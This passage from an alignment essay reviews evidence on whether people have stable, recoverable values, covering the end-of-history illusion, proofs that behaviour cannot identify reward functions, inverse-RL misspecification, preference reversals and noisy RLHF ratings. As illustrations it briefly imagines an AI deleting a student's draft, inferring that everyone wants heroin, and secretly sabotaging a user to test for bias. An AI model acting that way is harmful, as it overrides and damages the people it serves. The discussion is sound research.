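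In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied how much people expect their own values to change. They recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Participants rated the importance of ten basic values from Schwartz's inventory, such as security and success. The researchers then randomly assigned them to complete the ratings again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They compared each age group's predictions for the next decade with the memories of people ten years older, for example 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories.

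At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older remembered changing. The researchers found the same gap for personality, among 7,519 people, and for preferences such as favourite food and music, among 7,130. The gap was largest for values, with a standardised coefficient of −0.46, compared with −0.14 for personality and −0.19 for preferences. The gap for values narrowed with age but persisted among people over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people of all ages believe they have recently become who they will remain, and named this the end of history illusion.

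The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected within days that much of this could arise without any illusion, as Big Think reported. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 5 out of 9. She expects this to change over ten years but can't tell which way, and thinks 3 and 7 equally likely. Her best single guess is the average, 5, so the researchers record a predicted change of zero. Ten years later she is at 3 or 7, remembers having been at 5, and reports a change of 2. She has made no mistake, and the gap appears anyway. If *c* is her rating now, *p* is her uncertain future rating and E stands for the average over the possibilities, then

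|*c* − E(*p*)| ≤ E|*c* − *p*|

The left side is the distance between her best guess and today's rating, which is what the experiment measured for people looking ahead. The right side is how far she should expect to move, which is closer to what it measured for people looking back.

Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years and how much they would change over the next ten. Again, people expected less change than they remembered. That question avoids the arithmetic, but it doesn't mention values, and some people may have answered it by picturing one future self and noticing how familiar it looked. In a different test, 170 people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform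 next week. Uncertainty about future tastes should lower the first price, so Ellenberg's objection doesn't explain this result. But the concerts were hypothetical, and people may give up a favourite band more easily than a principle.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves and had no data on how they had actually changed. The original paper did compare its results with a survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity between the survey's two tests was 0.52, close to the 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities and well below the 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. This suggests that people remembered the amount of change roughly correctly. It doesn't resolve Ellenberg's objection, because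 sensible predictions would also differ less from the present than the actual outcomes do. The survey also covered only personality.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. They asked both groups to predict, report and recall their ratings of personality and values, and asked the graduating students to do the same for their scores on a quiz. On average across the measures, predicted change fell short of actual change by 0.72 standard deviations. Remembered change fell short by 0.51 standard deviations, so people may also underestimate how much they have already changed.

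Comparing predictions with actual change has the same arithmetic problem and may make it worse, because anyone who marks 6 one month and 7 the next for no particular reason counts as having changed. The researchers checked how consistently people answered their two personality questionnaires two weeks apart, and found correlations of 0.80 for the shorter one and 0.92 for the longer one. The longer questionnaire was the only measure that departed from the general pattern. One exception can't show that noise explains the other results, but we would expect it if noise explained some of them.

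In a result from the same study that is harder to dismiss, students predicted more improvement than they went on to experience, by 0.22 standard deviations. Molouki and colleagues counted a rise in a trait or value as an improvement because a separate group of 100 people mostly saw it that way. Uncertainty alone can't explain the gap, since surprises in both directions should roughly cancel out. But a student who expects to become a better person still expects her values to change. She may think they are moving in a particular direction, which is closer to believing in a good true self than to believing her values are stable.

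The later debate about life satisfaction had the same difficulty. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed 3,909 Americans and found that they underestimated how much their satisfaction would rise or fall. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) replied that only 36 per cent of the people in its own analysis had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent expected too much. Life satisfaction isn't a value, so these results matter less here than the students' ratings.

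The gap also varies between countries. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies in which British participants expected less change than they remembered, including in basic values, while Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered. The difference also appeared when the researchers asked directly about amounts of change, so Ellenberg's arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. According to The Psychologist, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura also found cultural differences when they compared about 5,000 Japanese and American adults. If people expect to stay the same by intuition, that intuition doesn't seem to be equally strong everywhere.

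### Intuition or training

These experiments suggest that the fixed-target picture may come from intuition, while the history of utility theory suggests that researchers may absorb it from the mathematics. In the first case, people who have never studied economics or machine learning should hold the picture too, and in the second, training should strengthen it.

The evidence for the first prediction is decent, at least for parts of the picture. Ten-month-olds, who have no training in economics, seem to treat a character's effort as a sign of a want that was already there. Adults readily say which of a stranger's changes express who the stranger really is. The evidence on stability is weaker, because of Ellenberg's objection and the Chinese results. None of these experiments suggests that untrained people think of values as precise. An infant can tell which of two toys a character prefers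 without working out an exact rate of exchange between them, and an adult can think that a drinker is good at heart without working one out either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does assume that kind of exactness, so precision is the part of the picture that researchers are most likely to have picked up from the mathematics.

The second prediction is harder to check with these studies, because they weren't designed to compare people with different training. The closest is a survey by Wright and colleagues, who asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. People rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else, but data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that the traits change about as much as characteristics such as self-esteem and income, and often more. Wright and colleagues add that economists often treat personality as fixed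 in their statistical models, and suggest that the general belief that personality is stable may have both intuitive and scientific sources. But their survey excluded anyone with a doctorate in psychology and didn't compare economists with anyone else. Economists may also hold personality constant only to keep their models simple.

If a survey found that economists believe in fixed values more than historians do, their training might not be the reason, since people who already think of wants as a ranking may be more likely to choose economics. A better test would be to question students before and after a course in microeconomics or reinforcement learning, and compare them with students taking an unrelated course. The cultural results suggest a second test, which would compare researchers who grew up in China with British colleagues who had the same training. If researchers assume that values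 are stable because it feels intuitive, the first group should be slower to assume it.

The two causes could easily work together. A student who already thinks that people have definite wants will probably accept a utility function without much argument, and after a few years of using one may find it hard to imagine wants any other way. The formal model can also shape the psychology, since psychologists borrowed the utility function from economics to describe what infants do.

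The participants in all these experiments were infants, television viewers, students, paid online workers and other members of the public. Alignment researchers may share their intuitions, but many have spent years arguing about what values are, and Steiner's case shows that someone can have the intuition and reject it.

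## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal of values

An AI can use the fixed-target picture only if it can find the target, and the obvious way is to watch what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a person's values.

They model a person in two parts. One is a reward function *R*, with values between −1 and 1. The other is a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, blind spots and biases. The result is a policy π, which lists what the person would do in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

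*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so their result doesn't depend on a shortage of data. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Any reward function is therefore compatible with any person's behaviour, given a suitable planner.

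### Cake or apple

Suppose a man in his kitchen always takes cake over an apple. Here are four explanations, with invented numbers.

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of apple | How he chooses | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the higher value | Cake |
| Cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lower value | Cake |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake regardless of value | Cake |
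| Weak-willed dieter | 0.4 | 0.6 | Adds 0.3 to anything with icing, then takes the higher | Cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the lover, the hater and the creature of habit degenerate, because anyone can build them mechanically from the behaviour. The dieter is closer to what they call a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about when people are being rational.

All four explanations predict the same choice, but an assistant that served the man's supposed reward function would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted. It would buy more cake for the lover and apples for the hater or the dieter, and it would have no reason to do anything for the creature of habit.

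Watching him at other meals doesn't help. If he takes the apple when his doctor is in the room, then under the cake-lover explanation the apple can have a value of 1 whenever the doctor is present. As with the randomly twitching robot, whatever he does gets a value of 1 and everything else gets 0. The hater's values are the same numbers with a minus sign, and the habit is the same as the policy.

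These explanations look silly, and a reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's plainer version of the argument, objected that they are easy to reject. That morning the reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If he always did the opposite of what he wanted, he must have wanted to stab himself, which seemed reason enough to reject that explanation. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but said that a huge number of wrong ones would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing in the right answer by hand. The reader replied that each test removes many bad candidates at once. Neither showed how many tests would be enough. The knife test also relies on our already knowing that people don't want to stab themselves, which we didn't learn from the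 man's behaviour alone.

In physics, the choice between theories that make identical predictions has no practical effect. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory to calculate the same satellite orbits. But the choice between theories of people's preferences matters once an AI acts on one of them. A commenter on that post imagines an AI that notices how happy people are once they try heroin, infers that everyone wants it, and concludes that people who don't take it are making a mistake.

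### How badly an assistant could do

The loss from serving the wrong reward function is called regret. If an assistant follows policy π when the person's reward function is *R*, its regret from situation *s* is the most reward it could have expected minus the reward it does expect:

Reg(π, *R*)(*s*) = *V*\*ᵣ(*s*) − *V*ᵖⁱᵣ(*s*)

Here the subscript stands for *R*, the star for the best possible policy, and the superscript on the last term for π. An assistant that knows nothing about *R* faces this bound:

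max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*)(*s*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)(*s*)

In words, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Suppose it has to serve the man either cake or an apple. The worst mistake is to serve the food he values at −1 when he values the other at 1, which gives a regret of 2. If it always serves cake, it risks that mistake. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward with those values is 0, while the best choice would give 1, so its regret is 1, half the worst possible.

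The bound means that behaviour can't rule out an assistant doing badly, not that the assistant will do badly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound in 2017 for programs that see a corrupted version of their reward. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put less weight on the bound and more on their argument about simplicity.

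### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only a short extra command, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy needs only another short command to produce a degenerate pair, so the degenerate pairs can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

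Suppose the simplest fitting pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra commands never add more than 200. Then the lover, the hater and the creature of habit each take at most 1,000,200 bits. Another short command puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. So any reasonable account of the man, including the dieter, has a counterpart of about the same length in which he wants the exact opposite.

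All this depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the extra commands add at most a constant *c*, and they call a language reasonable if *c* feels low enough. A NeurIPS reviewer complained about a similar constant in an earlier draft, because the result means little if the constant is large.

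Even a modest constant leaves room for doubt. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a pair 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. Simplicity might then strongly favour the dieter over his opposite, or just as easily the reverse. Which one it favours depends on details unrelated to what the man wants, such as whether the language has a shorter command for finding the largest number in a list or the smallest.

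The other half of the argument, that a reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reasonable pair has to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable pair would have to include the size of that difference. They add that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

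These points make it likely that any reasonable pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, since it comes from a human brain. If the brain works by something like a planner and a reward function, the reasonable pair could be the shortest way to write the policy down. The argument may also prove too much. A single "law" that lists every event in the universe would explain them all, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics. The proof therefore doesn't establish the conjecture, though the conjecture may well be true.

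Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we also count how long the program takes to run, the creature of habit does well, because his planner only has to look up what he does. If we ask only for a simple reward function, he does best, because his is zero everywhere. If we ask only for a simple planner, the cake lover does well. A commenter on *Reward learning summary* suggested favouring planners that would earn a high reward on average if someone gave them a reward function at random, as evolution might. That would count against the hater and the creature of habit, who would do badly with most reward functions. But a perfect maximiser would score best, which brings back the view that whatever a person does is what he wanted.

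### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add what they call normative assumptions, about which reward functions people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. An example would be "If a man keeps saying he regrets the cake, treat eating it as a mistake." They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that facts about what is can't imply what ought to be without some further premise. People face the same problem as machines, yet we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn from observation. Armstrong tries to spell out such assumptions in a later research agenda, and Steiner uses Armstrong and Mindermann's result in his case against the fixed-target picture.

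Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few assumptions would help an AI learn people's biases. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Most of us would say he misjudged how long it would take. An AI that assumed he overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that he enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

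Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the planner along with the rewards. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the person is close to optimal or the AI already knows the rewards for some of the tasks. They tested this on 12 simulated people who moved around small grids, some of them shortsighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. An AI that assumed perfect rationality learned rewards good enough to earn 67 per cent of the maximum on average, and one that assumed random slips earned 80 per cent. Learning the planner raised this to 86 per cent when the AI assumed the person was close to optimal, and to 90 per cent when it knew some of the rewards.

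When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point and trained the planner and rewards together, the figure fell to 3 per cent. Yet this version predicted behaviour better. For the shortsighted demonstrator, it predicted 63 per cent of moves on new grids, compared with 56 per cent for the version that started near optimal. Training had produced a planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour well but were useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

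Their experiment can't show whether real people have a reward function, because the simulated people were designed to have one. The learned planner, a network, was also less accurate than an exact planner. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, the exact planner earned 98 per cent and the network about 87 per cent.

### Slightly wrong models of people

No model of human bias will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the values inferred from behaviour. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people make only random mistakes harms the inference much more than the biases themselves do. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes she saw both concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to her.

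In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that for any set of observed actions from a continuous range, they can construct a person who differs only slightly from the AI's model but whose reward function the AI gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the AI saw. However, under a further condition, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition is, roughly, that once raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes them more likely to choose it.

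A reassuring pattern appeared in simulations and in a game in which 10 people tried to land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The closer the AI's model of the players came to how they actually played, the more accurately the AI inferred where they were trying to land.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that even a small error about how much a person discounts the future, or how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function best fits the data, which is rarely true, and for measuring error in a way that can make very different reward functions look close.

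The disagreement may partly stem from how much the AI has to learn. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function at all, so the AI can be wrong in many more ways. Human values are presumably more like the second case. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2026, also considers a demonstrator whose behaviour fits only a reward function near the true one. More data shrinks the other errors, but the paper concludes that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias".

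### When the planner is known

Even an exactly correct planner leaves some ambiguity, which researchers call partial identifiability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result. An observer can add a number Φ to each situation and adjust the rewards to compensate, without changing the behaviour they predict:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (expected Φ of the next situation) − Φ(*s*)

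Here β is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. In a simple example, a woman can stay at home, which is worth 2 to her, or walk through a park to a café. Setting out is worth 0 and entering the café is worth 10. If β is 1, so that there is no discounting, and Φ is 5 in the park and 0 everywhere else, then setting out and entering the café are now worth 5 each. The trip still totals 10, so both versions predict that she goes.

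Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is harmless while the AI stays in the environment where it learned the reward, but can do harm in others. If builders close the park and setting out leads only to a fence, the woman would rather stay at home. An assistant with the adjusted rewards still assigns setting out a value of 5, so it sends her to the fence. Watching what she does after the closure would correct this error. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is worse because watching her in new environments doesn't remove it.

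Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate what people want from a series of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together. Economists usually get an answer by assuming some of these, for example that people's beliefs about what will happen are accurate. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping every reward function that fits the behaviour and choosing whatever does best in the worst case. This works well if the set of reward functions is small. If the planner is unknown, the set contains every possible reward function, and the assistant in the kitchen would be back to tossing a coin.

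*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film fan who samples several genres and settles on thrillers. If we assume only that the fan's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, we can learn that thrillers are best but not how much better they are than comedies. If we assume that the fan picks worse films less often, in a precise mathematical relation to their value, that assumption lets us infer the size of the difference from the fan's mistakes.

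Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an AI that sees only a user's choices can tell if the user is biased. For example, an angler might have two fishing spots where he catches something on 40 and 60 per cent of trips, but remember half of his failures as successes. He would then remember catching something on 70 and 80 per cent of trips. An unbiased angler whose spots really were that good would behave identically if both started with the same beliefs and learned in the same way. An observer who saw only where they went could do no better than guess which angler was biased, however long it watched.

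An AI could test an angler for bias by secretly making one fishing spot fail every time. An unbiased angler would soon give up on the spot, but one with strong confirmation bias, who dismisses bad news about a spot he already trusts, would keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough forced failures will expose this kind of bias, but the test can fail when the distortion doesn't depend on what the person already believes. It also requires an assistant to sabotage the person it is supposed to help. An AI that could see what the angler catches as well as where he fishes might not need sabotage, because their proof of indistinguishability assumes that the AI can't see the catch.

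### A hidden function, or none

Armstrong and Mindermann start by assuming that a person has a reward function, then prove that an observer can't recover it from behaviour. A defender of the fixed-target picture can accept this, since some exact facts leave no trace, such as the number of hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died. But the proof never uses the assumption that one of the pairs of reward function and planning method that fit the behaviour is the real one. It would also hold for someone who had no reward function, so it supports neither side.

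Armstrong nevertheless opens his post by claiming that humans have no values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. His example is an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different button. Perhaps the agent likes the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it likes the second, and the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change what it likes. We already know the agent's entire program, so it is hard to see what further fact could decide between these interpretations.

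People are more complicated than this agent, and one commenter thought biology would help. He argued that if the switch damages an organism's evolutionary fitness, we have a reason to say that it overrode what the organism wanted. That is another doubtful normative assumption, because many people want contraception even though it reduces their evolutionary fitness.

Armstrong includes a person's brain wiring in what the observer knows. The theorem, however, uses only the policy, and two brains could produce the same policy in different ways. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's own appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand. She wants either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand those goals are exact opposites. She calls his bet. One program that would make her do so estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls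 if the chance is high. Another estimates from Bob's confident manner that she will probably lose, and calls because it expects her to lose. Both programs produce the same action, but anyone who could read the one she was using would have a good idea of which goal she had.

Brain measurements might help in a similar way, by showing, for instance, that the man in the kitchen reaches for cake before any part of his brain has compared it with the apple. But a brain lacks the labels a program has, such as "chance of winning", so someone has to decide which brain activity counts as wanting and which as habit. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that the answer would be no unless there was also a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

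Speech has the same limitation. In the formal model, saying "I wish I'd had the apple" is one more action, and we can fit it to the cake-lover explanation by supposing that the man enjoys saying so. It becomes evidence that he wanted the apple only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. Most of us would accept that assumption, and it would make the dieter explanation much more plausible than the cake-lover one. It would help less with a reluctant heroin addict, who says different things at different times of day.

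Shared judgements of irrationality may be the most promising source of the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks. If nearly everyone agrees that a social security number shouldn't affect how much someone will pay for chocolate, an AI can treat its effect as a bias. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in the true-self experiments, liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes showed who a stranger really was. Even people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

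## Whether preferences exist before the question is asked

If watching people can't reveal what they want, the obvious alternative is to ask them, but this works only if they already have an answer or can form one that doesn't depend on how the question is asked. Psychologists found reasons to doubt this in experiments with bets more than fifty years ago.

### The safe bet and the long shot

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets.

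| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. A student who knows what each bet is worth to him should ask more for the one he would rather play.

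The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they later asked a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. When students chose the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6 per cent of the time.

On average, the students priced long shots $3.56 above their average value and safe bets 7 cents below. A student who preferred to play the safe bet but priced the pair in the table this way would ask $7.50 for the long shot and $3.88 for the safe bet. If he would also pay those prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for $7.50, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.88. He would lose $3.62 without playing either bet.

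Random slips alone can't explain the reversals. Suppose the students truly prefer the safe bet in a fraction *p* of cases, and slip at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that this model fits their results only if *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.295, but that product can't exceed 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to make it easy for people to be consistent. Fourteen students played for real money, answered each question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. In one interview transcript, a student had chosen the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. The experimenters pressed all eleven to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could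 exploit their inconsistency to take their points. The other two refused, and insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the prizes affected only the students' prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices. One student said that his valuation of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

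This finding counts against the claim that preferences exist before anyone asks, but doesn't refute it. The students might have had a definite ranking that one of the two questions led them to misreport. Economists have debated this interpretation for decades.

### How economists responded

The first response was disbelief. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments designed to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They changed the method in several ways to remove possible flaws, but the reversals still occurred. Reversals even seemed more common when real money was at stake, although economists have since questioned how Grether and Plott measured this.

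Plott later proposed a way to keep the assumption that preferences are stable. His discovered preference hypothesis, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people have coherent preferences but may need incentives and practice before their decisions reflect them. Cox and Grether found some evidence for this in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996). The usual reversals appeared in the first round of an auction but became less common as people repeated the task and saw the results.

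But people who become consistent haven't necessarily discovered a preference. A student who watches a bet sell for about $4 in round after round may just adopt the going price. People also make many important decisions only a few times. Someone choosing between two cancer treatments doesn't get five practice rounds. And the people who rate chatbot answers rarely find out whether a rating was good.

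Many behavioural economists instead treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one such proposal, in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave conflicting answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor estimates how far the patient misjudged probabilities and overweighted losses, removes both effects, and acts on the preferences that remain.

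Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser trapped inside a shell of human psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann's model of a person has much the same two parts, with the reward function on the inside and the planner as the shell. They prove that behaviour doesn't show where one part ends and the other begins. Infante and colleagues doubt that there is a consistent chooser inside at all.

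Some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the pricing is complicated, we can safely say she wanted the cheaper one. Other cases have no such answer. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but that doesn't tell us which price is wrong.

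Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They ask whether he would stop doing this if he had unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. He would know what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But if those facts don't settle which is better for him, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is nearer the front. Removing all of Joe's limitations therefore needn't uncover a hidden preference.

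The statistician Leonard Savage once found that two of his own preferences were inconsistent with expected utility theory. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. To resolve the conflict, he asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had merely added a third preference and used it to overrule one of the others. A different line of reasoning might have led him to change the first preference instead.

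Defenders of purification have tried to justify it without assuming an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that the approach needs only a standard of rationality for how preferences should fit together, not a claim about how people reason. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, similarly finds it more plausible to read purified preferences as those a person ought to have, given that person's own desires. But she argues that the project can still fail, and gives the example of someone choosing a flat.

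| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

The renter prefers flat D to flat C because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that the renter ought to break this cycle. But the rules of rationality don't determine where she should break it, and her desires may not either. Until she decides, it may be indeterminate which flat suits her best. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that because she ought to have precise preferences, some particular precise preferences are already the right ones for her.

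Some economists have concluded that they should stop relying on stable preferences. Sugden proposes to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people use them consistently. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel rank one option above another only when people's choices don't depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and leave the other pairs unranked. Infante and colleagues suggest a smaller change for anyone who wants to keep the usual mathematics. An economist who maps unemployment may have to pick one address for a worker with two homes, without believing it is the worker's true home. A doctor could similarly make a patient's answers consistent without believing that they reveal the patient's true preferences. Alignment researchers can likewise use the fixed-target picture without believing it.

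### Defending a choice you didn't make

People sometimes fail to notice when an experimenter changes their answer, an effect called choice blindness. The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that people caught only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed and confident reasons for choices they had never made. When the experimenters reversed people's answers to moral questions, people caught between 33 and 50 per cent of the changes, and otherwise often defended the opposite of what they had said. People's later choices between faces also tended to follow the false feedback, and in one study, reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

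Wu tried the same trick on chatbot ratings. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, chose the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. For a question about Lucifer's name "morning star", one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

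These results are weaker evidence against existing preferences than they first appear. Someone can prefer one answer, forget its wording a minute later, and trust the website to show the one they chose. About 40 per cent of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations fitted the original answer better than the one on the screen, which suggests that participants retained part of their first judgment. An ordinary rating platform would also have recorded the original choice before any swap. The experiments give more reason to doubt people's explanations. If a participant can justify either answer with equal confidence, an AI that learns values from the reasons people give may learn reasons they invented afterwards.

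People caught more swaps on moral questions than on faces, as we would expect if they held firmer views about morality. They still missed at least half of the moral swaps.

### What is in the training data

Developers who use RLHF usually treat a rating as a sign of what the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings reflect no preference at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers on several issues. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and many answer differently when the survey offers "I don't know".

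Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four things that a rating might contain.

| What the rating contains | Example | What they suggest doing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no view | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view from whatever comes to mind | One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
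| Measurement error: the task or the rater's attention fails | One person scored a reply that only repeated the user's words at 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Stable preference: the rater has a view that lasts | Someone gives much the same score on another day and when the wording changes | Train on it, and keep real disagreements |

Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information. The person who gave 87 and 54 might have seen the Kanye reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other, and might care about both balance and directness. People can also have stable preferences about a different question from the one the developer had in mind. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can disagree even though each is consistent.

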